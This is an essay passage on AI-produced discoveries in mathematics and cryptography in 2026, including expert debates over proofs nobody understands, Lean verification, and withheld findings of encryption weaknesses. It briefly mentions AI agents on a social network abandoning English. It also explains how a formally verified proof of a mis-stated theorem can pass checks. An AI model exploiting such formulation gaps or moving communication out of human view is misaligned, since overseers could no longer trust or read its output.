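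This counts against Carter's claim that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. To deploy a discovery, people need to understand what to make, how to use it and how to tell if it is doing harm. They can do without the theory, though a doctor who doesn't know why a drug works is less able to guess which patients it will hurt. Carter allows that legibility is a matter of degree, and his main worry is the more modest one that useful discoveries will be lost in a mass of output that no institution can sort.

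Carter wants to create a "translation layer" between human and AI science without slowing AI down. It would consist of new archives for AI's findings, modeled on the databases where biologists already store protein data, and AI systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. He also wants researchers to watch how communities of AI scientists develop, so that people can see where AI science diverges from human science. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, some agents stopped using English, though Carter admits that what happened there was far from science.

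People who rely on a translator have the same difficulty as Golem's listeners, because they can't compare the translation with the original. A very fluent system might produce wrong explanations that satisfy everybody. The Humphries experiments suggest a way to test for this. Researchers could give the explanation to some chemists and ask them to predict the results of 100 experiments that it doesn't mention. Tossing a coin would get at least 80 right less than once in a billion attempts. If the chemists get 80 right, and chemists without the explanation do no better than a coin, then the first group has learned something real from it, though it may still be a simplification.

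### If all the mathematicians died

Some of this had already begun in mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture held that if such formulas pass a certain test, other formulas of the same kind can undo them. Claude found some that pass the test but turn different lists into the same result, so nothing can undo them. The counterexample is short enough to fit in a tweet, and anyone patient with algebra can confirm it without knowing why it exists.

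According to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* (2026), several leading mathematicians gathered on a popular blog to make sense of the counterexample, and found the explanation fascinating. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, called it "only a happy story", since people ended up understanding more than before. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal at the congress and announced that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He looks forward to an endless library of AI results for mathematicians to study. Both men are describing Chiang's textual hermeneutics applied to better texts.

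In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a post of July 2026, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers worries about whether anyone will be left who understands mathematics. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but no one would know how to use them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He then imagines that nobody dies, but AI takes away people's motivation to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, there might be far more written mathematics but no community that understood it.

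The loss would be easy to miss while it was happening. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts with 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year. If only five newcomers replace them, the field will still have 600 people after twenty years, and its conferences will look healthy enough. After forty years it will have 200, and the experts who could have trained a larger generation will have gone.

This is a better argument for human research than the one Chiang's narrator gives, because it doesn't depend on abundance or on anybody's goodwill. People who can read mathematics are useful even if AI is friendly, and more so if it isn't. Experts take many years to train, so a society can't wait to train them until it knows whether AI is friendly.

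Gowers was responding to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a workshop he had attended. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, but he didn't sign it, partly because it states that credit for results belongs to humans. He thinks that if one person gets an AI to solve a famous problem in a single attempt, with a machine-checked proof, and another works to understand and explain the solution, the second should get most of the credit. He suggests that future mathematicians might choose from a vast number of AI results and write books that make some of them vivid to readers.

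Chiang's scientists already give credit for interpretation, since the Humphries decipherment is named after its interpreter. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are older precedents. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that people remember them less for new discoveries than for organising known results.

### Is understanding the goal?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Three days after the release, Terence Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), signed by him and 24 other Fields Medal winners. Tao had until recently been one of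 AI's best-known supporters in mathematics. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* notes that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to show that human understanding had advanced, because the solver had almost certainly had a new idea, which others would then discuss and simplify until it reached a textbook. An AI can solve the problem without any person having had the idea. Another signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares this to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

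*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives a good example of the value of working on a problem yourself. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says among other things that two cubes never add up to a third. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, which for 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. He then took the gaps between those, 12, 18 and 24, and noticed that they go up by 6 each time. For fourth powers, repeating the process ends in a row of 24s, and in general nth powers end in a row of 1 × 2 × … × n. None of this proved the theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he met it later at school or university. A boy who asked an AI for the proof would have received something far beyond his understanding and might never have looked at the gaps.

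He still refused to sign. He argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems. He is closer to the second group, and he didn't want to tell a large part of the profession that they had the wrong temperament.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes much further in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He welcomes proofs that people can confirm but not follow, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians constantly use theorems they have never fully digested. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. Finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that a satellite receiver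 now does it for people with no expertise.

The comparison with navigation works for theorems that people want to use, because a sailor can use a correct position, or an engineer a correct formula, without knowing the theory behind it. The comparison works badly for Fermat's Last Theorem, which has almost no direct uses. Its value came mostly from the methods people invented while trying to prove it, so a proof nobody could follow would have been worth much less. Nguyen is probably right about a large share of mathematics, but the medallists are right about many of the problems that made headlines.

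Some people just want to know what is true, as Denisse Escobar Parra, a doctoral student at Santa Barbara, told Scientific American at the congress. She added that she didn't think it was bad for AI to speed things up. For such people, an incomprehensible proof still answers the question if it is correct, but correctness isn't guaranteed when a company publishes faster than anyone can read. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October a watershed. He says they contain some tremendous ideas, but are atrociously written, and that some are wrong. He isn't gloomy, though, and argues that even an AI that solved every problem in his own area would not have finished off number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish off chemistry.

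Badly written papers create work for human interpreters, including Chiang's scientists. If the metahumans had published clear explanations, Humphries would have been reading them instead of doing research. Real AI systems could explain their own results. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there. In July Gowers had already found language models fairly good at explaining proofs, and he saw no firm reason why a later one couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader. He thought something would still be lost if everyone learned alone, because much of the pleasure of mathematics comes from discussing it with other people. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sees a lot of value in human experts for now, but he doesn't know how long that will last,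 how to train the next ones, or whether they will want the job.

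## How far the stories apply to real machines

People often start discussions of real AI with a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, found that more than half the time he introduced the subject, the first response mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He calls this a mistake in reasoning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He first named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

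One objection is that writers invent and select events to make good fiction, so those events are not a representative sample of real ones. Suppose 1,000 real machines gave answers nobody could check, and ten of them caused disasters. Novelists might write novels about eight of the disasters and two of the 990 other machines. A reader who treated those ten novels as a sample would put the risk at 80% instead of 1%. Novelists can also invent disasters, so they could write just as many if the true risk were zero.

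A novelist has to decide whether something happens, while a forecaster can give it a 30% chance. A novelist also has to supply details, and each one makes the plot more convincing but the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. These problems remain even if nobody claims the films are true and their authors have at least tried to imagine the future, which is the defence Yudkowsky mentions.

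Stories may also shape what people expect of AI before anyone uses them in an argument. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears about AI in them into four pairs, such as the hope of an easier life and the fear of becoming obsolete. In *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey of the British public, they and Kate Coughlan asked about all eight hopes and fears. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey shows that the public shares many of the fears found in stories, but not that the fears came from them. Someone who expects to lose a job to a computer may have seen it happen to a colleague.

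### Change the ending

A writer knows whether the machine was right and usually tells the audience. Viewers of *A for Andromeda* know that the computer killed Christine, but the officials at Thorness think she died in an accident. By the time Fleming picks up the axe, the officials look like fools, partly because they don't know what the viewers know.

A reader can correct for this by stopping the story at the decision and imagining the opposite ending. If HARLIE's new machine had been an honest gift to humanity, the directors would still have been right to ask what they could do with it if HARLIE were switched off, because the question was easy to ask and an honest HARLIE could have answered it. But "Smash the computer" is good advice at Thorness only because Hoyle and Elliot made the computer hostile. In Sagan's *Contact*, the same advice would have prevented a safe trip across the galaxy.

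If advice drawn from a story works only when the story ends as written, it depends on something the characters didn't know, and people using a real machine won't know it either.

### What an invented case can do

Invented cases are bad evidence of how often something happens, but one is enough to refute a claim that something must always happen. Galileo used one against the belief that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. He imagined tying a small stone to a large one. If the belief were true, the small stone would hold the large one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the large stone alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. This contradiction gives a reason to doubt the belief without doing an experiment.

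"A Logic Named Joe" shows that a censor can't make a store of facts safe just by blocking the dangerous ones, because harmless facts can add up to a dangerous conclusion. This would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer.

Stories can also show readers an option that the characters missed. The engineers in "Escape!" could have sent a mouse through the jump before sending two men, and the Americans in *Colossus* could have put a person on the line to approve each message. A real committee could list options like these before its own machine gives any answers, while nobody is yet frightened or hoping to profit.

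An invented counterexample has to be possible. Langford's lethal picture refutes the claim that looking at a picture is safe only if such a picture could exist, and his explanation of it misuses Gödel's theorem. The options that characters miss also don't show that real engineers will be as careless. Asimov put two men in the ship instead of a mouse because the story needed characters who could be frightened and complain about the food.

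### The stories people remember

Stories about computers that seize missiles are better known than stories about computers that lose a student's timetable, so anyone who argues from memory has a biased sample even of fiction. Ascher's 1962 survey is a useful check. She concludes that some of the stories express the expectation that people will be destroyed by their inventions, but that more of them stress human responsibility, including for making decisions, choosing good uses and giving careful instructions.

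In some stories, the computers do what people have set them up to do. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist", the designer of a computer worries about what people will do with it, so he adds a circuit that makes it solve problems in pure mathematics and answer military ones with insults. In "Cybernetic Scheduler", a college uses a computer for registration, then lets it advise students on what to study and teachers on what to teach, and chaos follows.

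Ascher doesn't count how many stories fall under each theme, and she says her survey is not all-inclusive. Her bibliography lists 28 works of fiction but leaves out "A Logic Named Joe", "The Evitable Conflict" and "Ask a Foolish Question". Six of the 28 had appeared in *Computers and Automation*, the trade magazine that published her survey. Its readers may have especially liked stories in which the programmer's choices mattered. The survey also came out before *Colossus*, "Golem XIV" and *When HARLIE Was One*. Her finding is still good evidence that rebellion was only one of several popular plots.

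She also warns that leaving the last decision to a person may not mean much, because it can be "merely a last obvious step" once somebody else has chosen the questions and the data. This warning applies to real committees.

### Seventeen million lines

Very few characters in these stories can check an answer they don't understand. Chiang's geneticists do so through experiments, but most of the others either trust the machine or fear it. In mathematics, people can now check some answers that are too long for anyone to read.

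On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a formula that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of code instead of a traditional proof. The code was in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

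A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. Suppose someone wants to prove that 8,052 is even, given that it equals 12 × 671. One proof has two steps:

1. Every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 4. Since 8,052 is a multiple of 12, it is a multiple of 4.
2. Every multiple of 4 is even. Since 8,052 is a multiple of 4, it is even.

Lean treats each general rule as a procedure that takes a proof of one statement and returns a proof of another. The rule in the second step takes a proof that the number is a multiple of 4. The kernel checks that the first step supplied this proof, then accepts the second step. If the second step had used the rule that every multiple of 8 is even, the kernel would have rejected the proof, even though the rule and the conclusion are both true, because the first step showed only that the number is a multiple of 4. The kernel checks the proofs of the general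 rules in the same way, down to a few basic axioms.

None of this takes any insight, so the kernel can do it millions of times. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, even if the author was a dishonest AI. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is much smaller than the proof, and experts can read it. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. If two versions each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of accepting a certain faulty proof, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million. The true figure is probably higher, since two programmers can misread the same instructions in the same way.

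HARLIE's directors could not have used Lean to settle their vote, because nobody knows how to write "this machine will benefit the company" as a mathematical statement. Their engineers could have used it to check parts of the design, for instance by proving that a particular program always finishes. Microsoft originally developed Lean to check that software works as intended.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

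Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement its author typed, which may differ from the statement people had in mind. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a company asks an AI to prove that the company will never run at a loss, and someone uses these numbers to write this as "income minus spending is never less than zero". The AI could prove this in one line and Lean would accept the proof, because the statement is true of every company, even one that spends more than it earns.

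Ascher describes a comic version of this problem in "They've Been Working on …", in which a programmer leaves out a seemingly minor detail and a computer throws a whole railway into confusion. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes the same point about real proofs in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He warns that a Lean proof is very sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts.

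The experts at least have much less to read. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines of Lean, plus the definitions it relies on, and they can ignore most of the other 17 million lines.

Lean also makes authors prove things that no mathematician would bother to write down. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a short, well-known proof about algorithms that use random numbers. One step needs *n*ᵏ to be smaller than 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the input and *k* is fixed. With *k* = 3, this fails at *n* = 9, where 729 is more than 512, and holds from *n* = 10 onwards, so Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs. Another step is so "painfully obviously true" that Fortnow had left it out of his account of the proof, yet it is very complicated to write in Lean. A result that nobody doubts may therefore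 lack a machine-checked proof because its steps are hard to write in Lean.

### A hypothesis falls in October

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how checking and understanding can come at different times. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem similar to planning a party. Each guest sets a condition that can be met in any of three ways, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", and the host wants a guest list that satisfies everyone. A proposed list is easy to check, but finding one is hard because *n* people give 2ⁿ possible lists. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method must take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra people would double this minimum.

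An OpenAI model found a faster method on 16 October 2026. The company checked the proof in Lean the next day and published it on 26 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The new method's exponent is roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the exponent is still three quarters of *n* when the party has 2⁶⁴ possible guests, or about 18 billion billion. The method disproves the hypothesis, but it won't help hosts in practice.

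Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, so the difference is harmless here, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would not know which bound Lean had confirmed.

Fortnow wrote on 28 October that he had not verified the proof himself, but that the hypothesis was "toast". By then Anthropic had released its own refutation, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible bound to make the idea easier to follow. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. O'Donnell and Kintali already knew from the Lean proof that the result was correct, so they could spend their time on the idea instead of looking for errors.

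People can check without understanding too. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow, as a new graduate student in 1985, worked through every step of a difficult handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow writes that he "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. The medallists who want AI to serve understanding would presumably sympathise with the adviser.

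OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another leading expert, to study its proof. All three said nobody should take their involvement as certification, and they asked for the raw data. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's own advisory panel on mathematics opposed giving chosen people early access, because the choice could be biased and the company could benefit from the experts' reputations. The panel wanted companies to publish results openly, with Lean proofs and an account of how they chose the problems. That account matters for judging a track record, because a model that solves five problems out of five is much more reliable than one that solves five out of 5,000, but the five published proofs would look the same.

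### True, but how dangerous?

A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the result is safe to publish. It would accept a correct proof that a method breaks a bank's codes.

A proof checker such as Lean can't confirm that a result is dangerous. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof may not have the security implications people attribute to it. Suppose the best known attack on a code takes *n*³ steps for a key of length *n*, and a new one takes 1,000 × *n*². Lean could confirm both figures, but the new attack is faster only when *n* is above 1,000. If everybody uses keys of length 500, it takes twice as many steps as the old one.

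Something similar happened in November 2026, when an Anthropic employee sent about 20 cryptographers a 283-page paper the night before they met for a workshop at MIT. It described a way for quantum computers to attack lattice problems, the mathematics behind new codes meant to resist such computers. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that the cryptographers dropped everything to analyse it overnight. The method turned out to be much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. But the employee had told the group to share the paper only with close collaborators, and outsiders who heard that something big had happened started to imagine what it was.

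One man briefed on the paper posted its title as a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. thezvi records in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that somebody had worked out the title by the next morning. Anyone can check a guess by computing its hash, and a title is easier to guess than 283 pages. Anthropic published the paper that evening, along with three others, and the cryptographers released their assessment.

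### A finding kept back

Five days later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders cannot examine this result at all, since the statement names no algorithm and the companies are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant codes and pose no immediate threat to the public.

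The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new codes, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about the discoverers and the secrecy to the NSA.

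This is much better than the arrangement in Leinster's story, where one man keeps the machine in his cellar and answers to nobody. Two rival companies and two governments now say that something is wrong with the codes. But they are less independent than they look. The British agency learned of the discovery from the Americans, who learned of it from the companies, and Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had checked it. The companies also don't say whether they found the same weakness, and their findings support each other only if they did.

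Outsiders have to take more on trust about the danger than about the discovery. They can't judge the claim that there is no immediate threat, because they don't know how long an attack would take or what equipment it would need. They also can't see who has access to the methods. Neither they nor the two companies can know whether anyone else has made the same discovery. The statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and since two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, a third could probably do it too.

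Published results don't help much in judging withheld ones. Anthropic released the lattice papers because they had no practical consequences for today's security. If a company publishes only its harmless findings, as it probably should, outsiders can confirm many of them without checking any of the claims that matter most.

People can test an attack without seeing how it works. An outside body could create a new key by a public lottery and ask the companies to break it. Anybody could check the result, as they could with the factors of a large number. Green describes a similar check on an attack against HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, and anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers the secret keys.

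A public test of the December discoveries would carry a serious risk because it would reveal which system to attack, an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The test would also fail if the attack were still too slow to run. The companies could at least have published a hash of their full reports, with a long random number added so that nobody could guess the contents. When the reports came out, readers could have confirmed that nobody had rewritten them since, though not that they were correct.

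Secrecy also does harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. According to *The New York Times*, as cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research on cryptography. The companies appear to be continuing it, and argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That is a good reason if the defenders act quickly.

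The owner of an ordinary computer system can decide whether to move to the new codes early without settling these questions. Suppose moving two years early costs an extra £1 million, and a successful attack in those two years would cost £50 million. Moving early is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. Many organisations were going to move anyway because of the threat from quantum computers, so the advice would be fairly cheap to follow even if the discoveries came to nothing.

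The companies are following the same advice. They had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. The expense suggests that they believe the threat is real. The move is also one of the few claims in the statement that outsiders will be able to check, at least in part. A web browser can show which kind of code protects its connection to a site, so in July 2027 anyone can check the two companies' websites this way.
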